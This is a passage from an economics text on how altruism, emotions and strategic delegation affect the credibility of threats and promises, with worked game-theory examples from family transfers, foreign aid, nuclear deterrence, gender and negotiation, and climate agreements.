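In the first game, altruism only helps. In the second, players with an α of 0.5 can't sustain cooperation by grim trigger, however patient they are. Each is tempted to cheat, because cheating a cooperative partner gives a utility of 10, while cooperating gives 9. Once someone has cheated, the victim gets 3 by defecting to punish him and 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 by continuing to cooperate, so she would rather let him take advantage of her. A selfish victim would punish him, because she would get 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

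A party can be too altruistic to punish but not altruistic enough to be honest when T − R is greater than P − S, which means the gain from cheating a cooperative partner must be larger than what a victim saves by fighting back.

The failure depends on the kind of punishment, though. Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, which hurts both players. Suppose a cheater must cooperate from then on while the victim defects. With an α of 0.5, the cheater gets 5 by accepting this and 3 by resisting, so he accepts. The victim gets 10, so she is glad to carry it out. Cooperation now needs a discount factor of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for selfish players under grim trigger. Altruists who can't bring themselves to end a relationship may still be able to enforce an agreement by demanding compensation.

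In the second game, which comes from Bernheim and Stark, altruism makes the punishment itself milder. Each player owns one unit of a good and decides how much of it to give to the other. Each wants some of both goods, and a player's material payoff is

(share of own good kept × share of the other's good received)^¼

Both do best if each gives away half. In a single round, a selfish player keeps 99 per cent, the most the rules allow, and a player with an α of one ninth keeps 90 per cent. If either player cheats, both go back to this single-round behaviour forever.

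| | Selfish players | Players with α = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gained by cheating once | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Utility lost in each later round | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Discount factor needed | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Altruism reduces the temptation to cheat by a third but the punishment by more than half, so cooperation requires more patience. Alger and Weibull put the increase at 40 per cent, although their formulas give about a third. A little altruism can therefore be worse than none in this game, but complete altruists (α = 1) never gain by cheating and will cooperate however impatient they are.

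Parents face a similar difficulty when they threaten to stop supporting a grown child who won't work. Lindbeck and Nyberg, in *Raising Children to Work Hard*, argue that parents may overcome this by teaching the child early on to feel that living off others is wrong. A child who feels this way will work even though the parents' threat is empty. Generous social insurance gives parents less reason to teach this norm, and Lindbeck and Nyberg found some evidence that it weakens parents' efforts to do so.

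### Becker's reply: the rotten kid theorem

In the 1970s Becker reached a much more favourable conclusion about altruism in families. According to his *rotten kid theorem*, a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if an altruistic parent decides how to distribute the money after the child has acted.

Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, illustrates the theorem with a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. Suppose their parent keeps them equally well off, at 100 each. If the boy kicks her, he gains 5 and she loses 20, leaving them at 105 and 80. The parent then moves 12.5 from him to her, so both end up at 92.5, and the boy is 7.5 worse off than if he had left her alone. If he instead gained 20 from the kick and she lost only 5, both would end up at 107.5, and he would kick her. He therefore behaves as if he cared about her as much as about himself. The parent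 doesn't need to see the kick, only how happy the children are.

Here altruism makes the punishment credible, because the parent willingly takes money from the boy to make up his sister's loss.

The theorem requires that the parent act last and still be giving the child money when she does, or she would have nothing to take away. Money must also be able to make up for whatever the child has done. In 1989 the economist Theodore Bergstrom used counterexamples to show how restrictive this last condition is. The theorem needs transferable utility, meaning that whatever the children have done, moving a pound from one family member to another must take as much welfare from the first as it gives to the second.

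One of Bergstrom's counterexamples concerns lazy children. Suppose a parent has 90 and, like the friend in the saving example, ensures that her son ends up with a third of their combined money. He can earn 30 by doing a job he would do for anything over 15. Working would raise their combined money to 120 and his share from 30 to 40. He would gain only 10, so he stays in bed, although the family could have paid him 20 out of the 30 he earned and had 10 left over. The parent doesn't pay him extra for being tired, because tiredness doesn't make another pound more useful to him.

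In another counterexample, one member of the household wants a night light and another doesn't. If the light affects how much each of them enjoys spending money, the parent's transfers may not lead them to the choice that is best for the family.

Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, points out that Becker and Buchanan give altruists opposite advice. Becker's parent has to move last so that she can reward good behaviour, while Buchanan's Samaritan has to move first so that the recipient can't manipulate her. The best order depends on whether the altruist can later take back what the recipient gained by behaving badly. The parent can cancel out the pleasure of the kick by giving the boy less money, but the friend can't take back what the man spent last year. Bruce and Waldman (1990) showed that both can happen in the same family, where a child who expects money from a parent may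 do whatever raises the family's income and still save too little.

### Foreign aid

Donors often make aid conditional on reforms, but a donor that cares about the poor may not want to stop the aid when a government fails to reform. Jakob Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* (2000) models this as a Samaritan's dilemma. The donor gives more where the poor need more, and governments expect this, so they have little incentive to reduce poverty themselves. Svensson's preliminary statistical tests supported the prediction.

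Conditions on aid could partly solve the problem if the donor could bind itself to enforce them. Svensson showed that without such a commitment, the usual aid contract isn't *time-consistent*. The donor wants to threaten a cut before the government acts, but doesn't want to make the cut afterwards because the poor would suffer. Svensson suggested tying aid to particular projects, or having an agency that is less concerned about poverty distribute it.

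In *Samaritan Agents*, Hagen (2003) questioned whether an agency less concerned about poverty is always better. In his model, a donor divides a fixed budget between two countries after seeing how much each has produced. If aid works equally well in both, the donor makes their consumption equal. Each country therefore keeps only half of any extra income it produces, because the donor moves aid worth the other half to the other country. If income rises with the square root of investment, each country invests a quarter of what it would without aid and produces half as much. An agency with a different attitude to poverty would divide the money the same way, so appointing one would change nothing.

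Suppose instead that aid does less good in one of the countries. If that country produces more for itself, the donor saves a lot of aid, so the donor wants to encourage investment there. An agency that is more determined to equalise consumption lets that country keep more of what it earns, so the country invests more. Hagen found that the donor should then choose an agency more averse to poverty than itself, at least when returns to investment diminish quickly enough. But the agency in his model must spend the whole budget. A less caring agency would seem to have the greatest advantage when it can refuse to pay, and we can infer little about that case from his result.

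Berlinschi (2014) reports that the World Bank almost never cancels a programme, even when the recipient has obviously broken the conditions. Svensson's model would predict this, but altruism isn't the only possible reason. A recipient that loses its aid may be unable to repay its old loans, which gives even a selfish lender a motive to continue. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) add that the politics of aid bureaucracies can make threats of sanctions hard to believe. Governments may escape the conditions for other reasons, such as competition among donors and the cost of monitoring how they use the money. Svensson's later article, *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006), puts more emphasis on accountability. The taxpayers who fund aid and the people it is meant to help live in different countries, so nobody really answers for the results.

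A lender worried about its old loans should be most lenient with the countries that owe it most, while an altruistic donor should be most lenient where a cut would hurt the poor most. Many poor countries also have large debts, so it is hard to tell these motives apart by looking at which programmes survive.

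## When caring makes refusals and threats credible

A donor that cares about the poor has trouble threatening to cut their aid, because the government it is threatening knows how much the donor would hate to do so. In other cases, being known to care helps the altruist. A counterpart who knows what a negotiator would hate to sacrifice may believe her when she says she will go no lower, and an attacker may believe an altruist's promise to defend someone she cares about.

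### Refusals that need no bet

In Schelling's house sale, the buyer needs a bet to make his stated limit true. A negotiator who would have to sacrifice people she cares about may not need one, because her limit is already true. If the armed group spends whatever the agency concedes on raids, and the villagers lose one unit for each unit conceded, an agency with an α of 0.5 can truthfully say that it prefers no deal to any share under a third.

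The group may still think the agency is bluffing, because a selfish agency would want to make the same claim. Suppose the surplus is 90. Under the Nash solution, the agency gets 60 if the group thinks it cares about the villagers and 45 if the group thinks it is selfish. Suppose also that, before the talks, the agency digs a well that costs 18 and is worth 24 to the villagers. A selfish agency would not do this, because it would spend 18 to gain 15. A caring agency gets satisfaction worth 12 from the villagers' benefit, so the well costs it only 6 on balance. The better terms are worth 22.5 to it, made up of 15 in money and 7.5 because the group has less to spend on raids. Seeing the well gives the group good reason to believe the agency's refusal, but also to think that the agency would pay a ransom for a villager.

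### Promises to defend someone

A negotiator can carry out a refusal by doing nothing. A promise to defend someone is harder to believe because keeping it means making sacrifices after the promise has failed to prevent an attack.

Suppose an attacker threatens a party's ally. Fighting back would cost the defender r and save the ally s. A defender with altruistic weight α fights if

αs > r

If r = 3 and s = 10, the defender will fight for the ally only if α is above 0.3. At α = 0.2, rescuing the ally is worth only 2 to the defender, which is less than r, so an attacker who knows this can ignore the promise. At α = 0.5, the rescue is worth 5, which is more than r, so the defender fights.

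The attacker doesn't have to be certain of this. If it would gain 4 from an unresisted attack and lose 6 from a resisted one, it won't attack as long as it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the defender's α is above 0.3.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found that a threat can't extract money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and nothing binds the threatener to do so. Altruism can remove this obstacle, because at an α of 0.5 the defender gains 2 by fighting. They also found that when the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat, its success depends on whether it can be repeated after the victim pays. The defender's promise avoids this problem because fighting benefits the defender only when the ally is under attack, so a potential attacker that doesn't attack has no reason to fear it.

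The s in the formula is what fighting would save, which may be much less than what the ally has lost.

| Attack on the ally | Cost of fighting | What fighting saves | Defender fights if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that fighting can completely reverse | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| One the defender discovers late | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| One of five small seizures | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One that has already destroyed everything | 3 | 0 | Never fights |

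The third row shows what strategists call salami tactics, in which an attacker takes a little at a time. The attacker might take all 10 from an ally this way, even if the ally's defender would have fought over a single large attack. A defender who foresees the other four seizures has reason to resist the first, but only if fighting then would prevent them, and the attacker will insist each time that it wants nothing more.

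Altruism supports a promise to rescue an ally. In the last row, however, even a defender who loves the ally has no altruistic reason to retaliate unless doing so would protect someone else.

### The American promise to defend Europe

*Extended deterrence* means preventing an attack on an ally by promising to defend it. The best-known case is the American promise to defend Western Europe during the Cold War. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that the Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's conventional forces, so a general war in Europe would almost certainly have led the United States to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have retaliated with its own.

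The United States would have lost far more than 3 in such a war. If r is 30 and s is still 10, α must be above 3, meaning Americans would have to care more than three times as much about Europeans as about themselves. Slantchev notes that many people on both sides of the Atlantic doubted that the United States would fight such a war. There were serious proposals to give the Germans direct control of NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, on the grounds that the Germans, who would be defending their own country, could more credibly commit to using them against an invasion.

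The United States instead stationed troops in Europe. They were too few to win a land war, but Slantchev describes two ways they supported the promise. They served as "plate glass", because the Soviet army could get past them only by attacking in strength, which ruled out salami tactics. They were also a *tripwire*, because an invasion would have killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the United States would then have had to fight "even if it cared little for Europe itself".

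One way to read the tripwire is that it put people whom the American government valued highly among people it valued less. If fighting would also save t among the defender's own troops, and the defender counts them at full weight, it fights if

αs + t > r

A defender with an α of 0.1 won't accept a loss of 3 to save its ally 10, but it will if fighting also saves 2.5 among its own troops. This can't fully explain why stationing troops with an ally makes a threat credible, because saving 2.5 would not justify a war with losses of 30. Slantchev also reports Schelling's remark that the troops were there to die gloriously. Once they were dead, the United States could not have fought to save them. If their deaths had brought it into the war, the reason would have been public anger, concern for the country's reputation or the momentum of the fighting.

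Strategists' reliance on a tripwire suggests that they did not think concern for allies was credible enough alone. Americans may still have cared about Europeans, since even an α of 0.5 would have been far too low if r was 30. The United States also had its own reasons to keep Western Europe out of Soviet hands, so the promise cannot be attributed to altruism alone. Slantchev says the tripwire worked in Europe but not elsewhere. Even in Europe, its effect is hard to know because the Soviet Union might not have invaded without it.

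The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to make such valuations irrelevant. According to Slantchev, he told the Americans that it did not matter which side valued Berlin more, because Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting began. An automatic threat doesn't depend on anyone's α, but it can start a war by accident.

### Threats that would hurt innocent people

Defending an ally can kill people who had no part in the attack. If fighting would cost these people n, and the defender cares about them as much as about the ally, it fights if

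α(s − n) > r

With r = 3 and s = 10, the required α rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when n is 4 and to 1.5 when n is 8. If n is 10 or more, no degree of altruism makes the defender fight. The agency's threat to close its clinic had the same weakness.

A defender's threat to fight is more believable if it cares more about its ally than about the attacker's civilians. Suppose n is 8 and the defender gives the ally a weight of 0.5. If it gives the attacker's civilians a weight of 0.1, fighting is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, which is more than the cost of 3. If it gives them 0.5 as well, fighting is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, which is less than the cost, so the threat is not credible.

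Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that a hundred million Soviet deaths would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack. In the formula, s would be close to zero and n enormous. A government that gave any real weight to Soviet citizens would have no altruistic reason to retaliate once deterrence had failed.

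Such a government might still make the threat. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, argues that a military commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation even though carrying out the threat would ordinarily be wrong. But the threat won't deter an enemy who knows that the commander never does what is wrong. Permission to make the threat therefore helps only a commander whose conscience the enemy doubts, or who can convince the enemy that someone else will decide whether to retaliate.

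Schelling's chapter includes an example of the latter from Shakespeare. Henry V stands before the French town of Harfleur and urges its people to surrender while he can still control his soldiers. He describes what the soldiers will do to them if the siege goes on, but does not have to claim that he wants it. A merciful king can make this threat as well as a cruel king can, provided the town believes he will lose control.

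### Frank and Hirshleifer on emotions

Altruism can't explain why someone would carry out a threat that saves nobody, but anger can. Jack Hirshleifer developed this idea in his 1987 paper *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Robert Frank made a similar argument the same year and expanded it in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt can stop a person from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make a person punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Like the other dispositions that serve as commitments, these emotions help only if other people can recognise them.

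According to Critoph's *Essays on Conflict Economics* (2019), Hirshleifer divided emotions into *affections*, which are stable feelings of goodwill or ill will towards particular people, and *passions*, such as anger and gratitude, which depend on what the other person has done. Love is an affection, and a fixed α is a simple way to represent it. Hirshleifer thought affections need not conflict with rational choice, because a person can weigh someone else's welfare like anything else they value. He found passions harder to reconcile with rational choice. Frank, by contrast, treated passions as stable traits that serve a person's own interests overall.

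Anger can be added to the defence formula as a weight β on hurting the attacker. If retaliation would cost the attacker l, an angry defender retaliates when

αs + βl > r

Suppose the ally is already beyond help, so s is zero. With l = 10 and β = 0.4, revenge is worth 4 to the defender, more than the 3 the defender loses by taking it. Hirshleifer showed that fear of this kind of punishment can lead a selfish person to cooperate.

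Love makes people defend a loved one while there is still something to save, and keep promises when breaking them would hurt a loved one. Suppose a person could gain 3 by cheating her partner, who would lose 10. She will be honest if her α for the partner is above 0.3, whether or not anyone could punish her. Love does not reliably make her punish the partner for cheating, however. But people tend to get angry when somebody hurts a person they love, so an attacker may have reason to fear revenge from an altruist, even though the altruist's α alone would not produce it.

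Guilt can also make a promise believable, without love or anger. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells a problem of Schelling's in which a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but would have no reason to keep her word once free. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could expose the other, but few victims have committed one. She is unlikely to love the kidnapper, and her anger would make things worse. Her promise is believable if he can see that she would feel too guilty to break it.

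Someone who lacks the right feelings might try to acquire them. The philosopher MacIntosh (2022) argues that when forming an intention to retaliate or cooperate would serve a person's aims, it is rational to revise those aims so that carrying out the intention would serve them too. A person who wants others to trust her promise must come to care more about keeping promises than about what she would gain by breaking one. Carrying out her intention would then no longer go against her aims, which avoids the problem with Parfit's coconut. Similarly, a defender with an α of 0.2 would benefit from raising it above 0.3. But people can't easily change how much they care about someone, which is partly why others take their feelings as evidence of what they will do.

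Making a threat can itself produce some of the anger needed to carry it out. *Credible Threats* (2025) starts from the theory that people get angry when they receive less than they expected. On this theory, someone who makes a threat expects the other player to respect it, and gets angrier if they don't. In the paper's bargaining experiment, only some participants could send the other player a message. The messages raised the senders' expectations, led to more punishment at the punisher's own expense, and deterred the other players from exploiting their position.

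Some critics accept that emotions matter in bargaining but reject Frank's explanation. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that his theory relies on Gauthier's view that it can be rational to cooperate even when cheating would pay, and that Gauthier's critics have badly damaged this view. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination* proposes that emotional expressions are signals that evolved to show how strongly someone wants something. Such a signal is enough to make a promise of defence credible. If the attacker can see that the defender's α is above 0.3, nothing has to bind the defender to fight, because the defender will want to.

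### Can love and anger be faked?

If appearing loving or angry brings better terms, people who feel neither have a reason to fake it. *Reputational Pressures*, a chapter on trust and deception, says that people are generally poor at telling liars from truth-tellers and only somewhat better at predicting who will cooperate.

In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of an actress posing as the responder, with either an angry or a neutral face. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50 per cent, her expression made no difference, probably because proposers already believed that she would reject a lower offer. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger makes a doubtful threat more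 credible.

The result also suggests that people can fake anger. The actress had been trained to show a genuine expression, but the experimenters wrote her message, and the strangers who received it had done nothing to annoy her. This worked in a single brief encounter over a dollar, but it may not work on a counterpart who has seen her back down before. President Nixon tried something similar with what he called the "Madman Theory", which Collins discusses in *Emotions*. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, but the war continued for years.

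Friendly expressions seem to be less useful to the person who makes them. In another experiment, Reed and DeScioli recorded people's faces as they talked before a prisoner's dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, even when their smiles lacked the movement around the eyes that marks a felt smile. But the players who saw the smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the other players may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage, either of which can cause trouble for an altruist.

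Love is perhaps harder than anger to fake over a long period, because the evidence for it is usually a record of sacrifices. A selfish agency can cheaply send a sympathetic negotiator to one meeting, but to build that record it would have to pay for something like a well.

### Negotiating for someone else

If concern for others makes people firmer, they might get better terms when negotiating for someone else than for themselves. Women did so in two sets of experiments, although these were designed to study gender, not altruism.

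*Constraints and Triggers* (Bowles, Babcock and McGinn, 2005) reports four studies. The first two, one in the field and one in the laboratory, found that gender matters less when there is less ambiguity. In the third, whether people negotiated for themselves or for someone else affected women's results more than men's. The fourth made the economic structure of the negotiation less ambiguous, which reduced this effect.

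Amanatullah and Morris (2010), in *Negotiating gender roles*, had men and women bargain over a salary in a laboratory experiment, either for themselves or for another person. Columbia Business School reports that women were less assertive when bargaining for themselves because they were also trying to keep other people's approval. Women bargaining for someone else did not hold back in this way. According to *Role of gender in workplace negotiations* (2011), whom the men bargained for did not affect their results.

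Concern for the beneficiary does not explain this pattern well. Suppose a woman can get another $1,000 by holding out, but would pay $700 to avoid the discomfort of doing so. She holds out if the money is for herself, but gives way if it is for a colleague whose welfare she weights at α = 0.5, because the money is then worth only $500 to her. The women in these experiments did the opposite. Unless they cared more about the other person than about themselves, they must have found holding out less unpleasant when acting for someone else. Concern also does not explain why men did no better as representatives, unless men cared less about the people they represented.

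*Negotiating gender roles* (2010) attributes the difference to fear of backlash. Women expected others to dislike them for bargaining hard for themselves, but not for someone else. Caring still has a part in this explanation, because people expect women to be caring and see firmness on another's behalf as caring. But the backlash depends on how the negotiator's behaviour looks to others, so she might avoid it even if she cares little about the person she represents.

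Other research also suggests that the role matters. *Women at the Bargaining Table* (2009) reviews evidence that backlash is weaker where people regard assertiveness as normal for women. Schneider, Tinsley and colleagues argue in *Likeability v. Competence* (2010) that female lawyers face less of a choice between seeming likeable and seeming competent than female politicians do. In *Negotiate Now* (2012), an interview in The Alcalde, Amanatullah advises women to present a request as being for their family, team or project. Following this advice changes how a woman describes her request without changing how much she cares about anyone.

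The role effect is now less certain. Mazei and colleagues (2026) ran a close replication of Amanatullah and Morris's experiment, with mixed results. The effect of bargaining for someone else did not differ between women and men, either in how much backlash they expected or in the salaries they requested. An experiment could test the effect of concern directly by making every participant a representative and varying only how much they care about the beneficiary, for example by having some bargain for a friend and others for a stranger.

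## Appointing a negotiator who cares less, or more

A party that sends someone else to bargain can often choose how much that person cares. *Strategic delegation* means appointing a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own in order to get better terms. It provides a check on the arguments so far, because a party should want a negotiator who cares less than it does if concern weakens its position, and one who cares more if concern strengthens it.

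The earlier Nash calculations for the aid agency bear this out. The table shows the agency's share of the surplus with three different negotiators.

| The agency bargains with | Selfish negotiator | Negotiator who cares as much as the agency | Negotiator who cares twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-operative it wants to help | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A group that threatens to burn the villagers' grain | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
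| A group that will spend its share on raids | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The agency's own preferences stay the same whoever it sends. It prefers a larger share in every row, because the two sides always reach a deal. It should therefore send a selfish negotiator to the first two meetings and an unusually worried one to the third.

However, a negotiator who suits one demand may not suit another. In the earlier examples, a selfish negotiator would refuse to pay a ransom but would also reveal the location of the villagers' grain.

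### When both sides send a reluctant delegate

Economists usually model delegation as a two-stage game. Two *principals*, such as governments or voters, each choose a delegate, and the delegates then bargain according to their own preferences. Before choosing, each principal has to predict what deal each possible pair of delegates would reach.

Much of this research is about pollution that crosses borders. The models test the effect of altruism indirectly, because a green voter may want less pollution for her own sake. But like an altruist, she will pay for something that also benefits her counterpart, who can take advantage of this.

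In a simple example using the model from *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024), two countries decide how far to cut their emissions. Each unit that either country cuts is worth 1 to each of them, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Acting alone, each cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than that cut is worth to it. Each then gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the voters could negotiate in person, they would count the benefit to both countries and agree to cut 2 units each, which would give each country 4 − 2 = 2.

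Now suppose country A sends a delegate who counts an extra cost of 1 for every unit her country cuts. She agrees to cut only 1 unit, while B still cuts 2. A's voters get 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and B's get 3 − 2 = 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B sends a like-minded delegate | B sends a reluctant delegate |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a like-minded delegate | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| A sends a reluctant delegate | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

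A's voters gain by sending the reluctant delegate whatever B does, and the same is true of B's voters. Both countries therefore send one, and the talks produce the same cuts as no talks. Harstad notes that delegation exactly cancels out the benefit of cooperation only in this particular model. The idea that a reluctant agent gets better terms goes back to Schelling's 1956 essay.

### Voters who elect less green governments

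*International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics* (Siqueira 2003) models two countries that each tax a good whose use causes emissions. Voters elect politicians who are less green than they are, which commits their country to a low tax and leaves more of the burden to the other country. The result can be worse for the typical voter than if she had set the tax herself. Voters have no incentive to elect less green politicians if the pollution crosses the border in only one direction, or if they expect the politicians to coordinate their policies successfully.

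Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, were more pessimistic about cooperation. When pollution is fully global, voters elect politicians who ignore the environment, and the agreement they negotiate achieves nothing. Voters can even be better off when governments cannot negotiate, because voters may then elect greener politicians. The disagreement with Siqueira is presumably about what cooperation involves. Voters have a reason to send someone reluctant if politicians have to bargain over who cuts how much, but not if they simply coordinate.

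Later models are less bleak. *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2021) assumes that each further cut in emissions costs a country more than the last. In this model, governments still send delegates who care less about the environment than they do, but the delegates can care somewhat, and total emissions are lower than without cooperation. One of the governments may still be worse off than if it had not negotiated.

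Habla and Winkler's *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (2017) found the same incentive where countries don't negotiate over emissions but let their firms trade permits across borders. Each government appoints an official who decides how many permits to issue. Suppose two identical countries would each emit 10 units without any policy. The cost of cutting one more unit equals the number already cut, and each unit emitted anywhere causes 2 in damage to each country. If the permit markets are separate, each country issues 8 permits whatever the other does, so neither government gains by appointing someone less green than itself.

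If the countries link their markets, an official who counts only 60 per cent of the damage issues 9.2 permits. The extra permits lower the price, so the other country gains less from issuing its own. It issues 7.6 and buys 0.8 from abroad. The payoff to the government that appointed this official rises from 16 to 16.4, while the other government's falls to about 13.8. When both governments choose strategically, each appoints an official who counts two thirds of the damage, and each gets about 14.4. They would do better to keep their markets separate, and Habla and Winkler suggest that this may be one reason so few countries have linked theirs.

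Separate markets don't always remove the problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2015), assumes that each further unit of emissions does more damage than the last. One country's restraint then makes further cuts less urgent for the other, so governments appoint officials who are less green even without a shared market.

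### Cutting emissions before the talks

A green country might instead cut its emissions first and hope others will follow. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, argued that this can backfire. Urs Steiner Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that one country in Hoel's model values emission cuts for more than their economic benefit to itself, so it cuts more than its economic interest requires. Without negotiations, the other country responds by cutting less, because the air is already cleaner. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the green country's own cut.

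If negotiations follow, total emissions can rise. Suppose, in the example of countries A and B, that cutting any given amount now costs A four times as much as before. Under Nash's solution, A cuts 0.65 units and B cuts 1.63. Now suppose A commits beforehand to cutting at least 0.54 units, rather than the 0.25 it would otherwise cut without an agreement. This makes the outcome of failed talks better for B and worse for A. In the new agreement, A cuts 0.75 and B only 1.5, so total cuts fall from 2.28 to 2.25, because A's expensive cuts have replaced a larger amount of B's cheaper ones. The increase in emissions is small, but A's payoff falls from 1.44 to 1.13.

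Brandt points out that restraint may still help if it conveys information. Suppose cutting emissions costs roughly the same everywhere, and one country discovers that the cost is lower than people thought. Other countries have reason to doubt an announcement, but a large cut can convince them, and they may then cut more themselves. But the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response, and it will often have expected too much.

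### When voters want a keener delegate

A delegate who wants the public good more than the voters do can also have the advantage. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, studied districts that share the cost of local projects through a common budget. Suppose a park costs 100 and is worth 80 to the voters in the district that gets it. They wouldn't build it with their own money, but if two districts split the bill, each would pay only 50 for its own park and gain 30.

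If a legislature builds whatever its representatives consider worth the cost, it will reject the park when the district's representative values it at 80, as the voters do. The voters therefore elect someone who values it at 120. When both districts do this, the legislature builds two parks, and each district pays 100 in all for a park worth 80 to it. The districts spend too much, and the countries cut too little, because each group of voters hopes the other will bear part of the cost.

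*On the strategic use of representative democracy in international agreements* (Rota-Graziosi, 2006) reports that other economists have found that too little spending can persist under a common government. One of the models behind this conclusion allows for costs that districts can't share. If a district must bear such costs alone, a keen representative mainly commits it to paying more.

Voters may also want a greener delegate when one country's effort makes the other's more useful. Nishimura and Terai (2010), in *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making*, give the example of a shared river that either country can poison by itself. Cleaning up one side does little good unless the other side is clean too. They measure how easily one country's effort replaces the other's with a number q, which is 1 if the efforts are perfect substitutes and falls as they come to depend on each other.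 When the two countries make the same choice, the delegate's concern is

(2 − 2q) / (2 − q)

times the voter's own. At q = 0.5, voters choose someone with two thirds of their concern. At q = 0 they choose someone like themselves, and at q = −2 someone who cares one and a half times as much. In the extreme case, where only the weaker effort counts, the delegates care twice as much as the voters and clean up the river to the level that is best for both countries. They do so without any negotiation.

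Whether a principal does better with a reluctant or a keen delegate depends on how the counterpart responds to a more willing one. A reluctant delegate is better if the counterpart would leave more of the work to a willing one, while a keen delegate is better if the counterpart would respond by contributing more or paying part of the bill.

Whether a country gains by appointing a negotiator who cares less depends on the voting rule and on whether countries can pay each other. Harstad considers a joint project that countries can only accept or reject. If they can't pay each other, each does best to send a delegate who shares its views. If they can, and everyone must agree, a delegate who dislikes the project gets more compensation, so countries send reluctant ones. Under majority rule, countries also have a reason to send an enthusiast, because whoever assembles the majority looks for supporters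 who need the least compensation, and a country left out may have to pay towards a project it voted against.

A party may also want different people to negotiate an agreement and to carry it out. Harstad notes that a country can make its promises more credible by having them enforced by officials who lose less by keeping them. Other countries may then be willing to promise more in return.

### The delegate's authority if talks fail

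In the two-country example, B's voters accept a deal worth 1 to them when only A sends a reluctant delegate, although they would get 1.5 if the voters of both countries acted alone. They accept because if the talks failed, A's delegate would cut nothing and B would get 0.5. If A's voters could take back the decision after the talks failed, B would refuse any deal worth less than 1.5.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, showed how much this authority matters. In his model, the principals are citizens of two nations that divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both. If talks fail, the principals decide what to do under *weak delegation*, and the delegates decide under *strong delegation*. The table gives his results for two identical principals who put a weight of 0.2 on the private good.

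| Arrangement | Delegate's weight on the private good | Resources spent on the public good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | None sent | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | None sent | 90% | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

Weak delegation always leaves both principals better off than if they had not negotiated, since each could have done at least that well by negotiating in person. But at least one of them does worse than if both had negotiated in person. Strong delegation can leave both worse off than if they had never negotiated, as it does here. A delegate who cares little about the public good would provide little of it if talks broke down, so each principal can threaten the other nation by appointing such a delegate.

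Segendorff found that principals who can choose how much authority to give their delegates give them full authority, because it makes the threat stronger. Rota-Graziosi reached a similar conclusion about voters, who in his model choose what he calls a "powerful conservative representative". He proposes that the treaty itself require a referendum in every country after the negotiations. A single country can't solve the problem by limiting only its own delegate, because it would give up its threat while the other side kept one.

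### Rewarding a delegate for failure

A principal who can't find a suitably indifferent delegate may be able to create one with a contract. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, Kirstein (2024) considered contracts that pay a delegate a percentage of what she wins, a bonus if she fails to reach an agreement, or both. Kirstein found that the best contract combines a small percentage with a large bonus.

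Suppose the aid agency offers its delegate 5 per cent of its share of a surplus of 1, or 0.04 if there is no deal. She will refuse any share below 0.8, because 5 per cent of 0.8 is 0.04. The Nash solution is halfway between 0.8 and 1, so she wins 0.9. The agency keeps 0.855 after paying her, whereas a selfish agency that negotiated for itself would get 0.5. Kirstein's best contract does not depend on the delegate's skill as a bargainer.

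The contract works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's essay. For an altruist, it carries the same risks as his defences against kidnappers, because the group may not know about the contract or may expect the agency to cancel it.

### Evidence from real appointments

There is little evidence that voters or governments choose delegates for these reasons. Habla and Winkler give the example of Miguel Arias Cañete, a centre-right politician from a family involved in the oil industry, who became the European Union's climate commissioner in 2014. They think his appointment may have sent other countries a strong signal. Arvaniti and Habla mention two of President Trump's nominees for environmental posts, a coal lobbyist and a former Texas official who had called carbon dioxide the "gas of life".

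Neither case shows strategic delegation. The theory requires a principal who is greener than the delegate, but Arvaniti and Habla present Trump's nominees as reflecting his own views. Cañete's appointment could have had ordinary political causes, and nothing in the example indicates that anyone chose him to obtain larger cuts from other countries.

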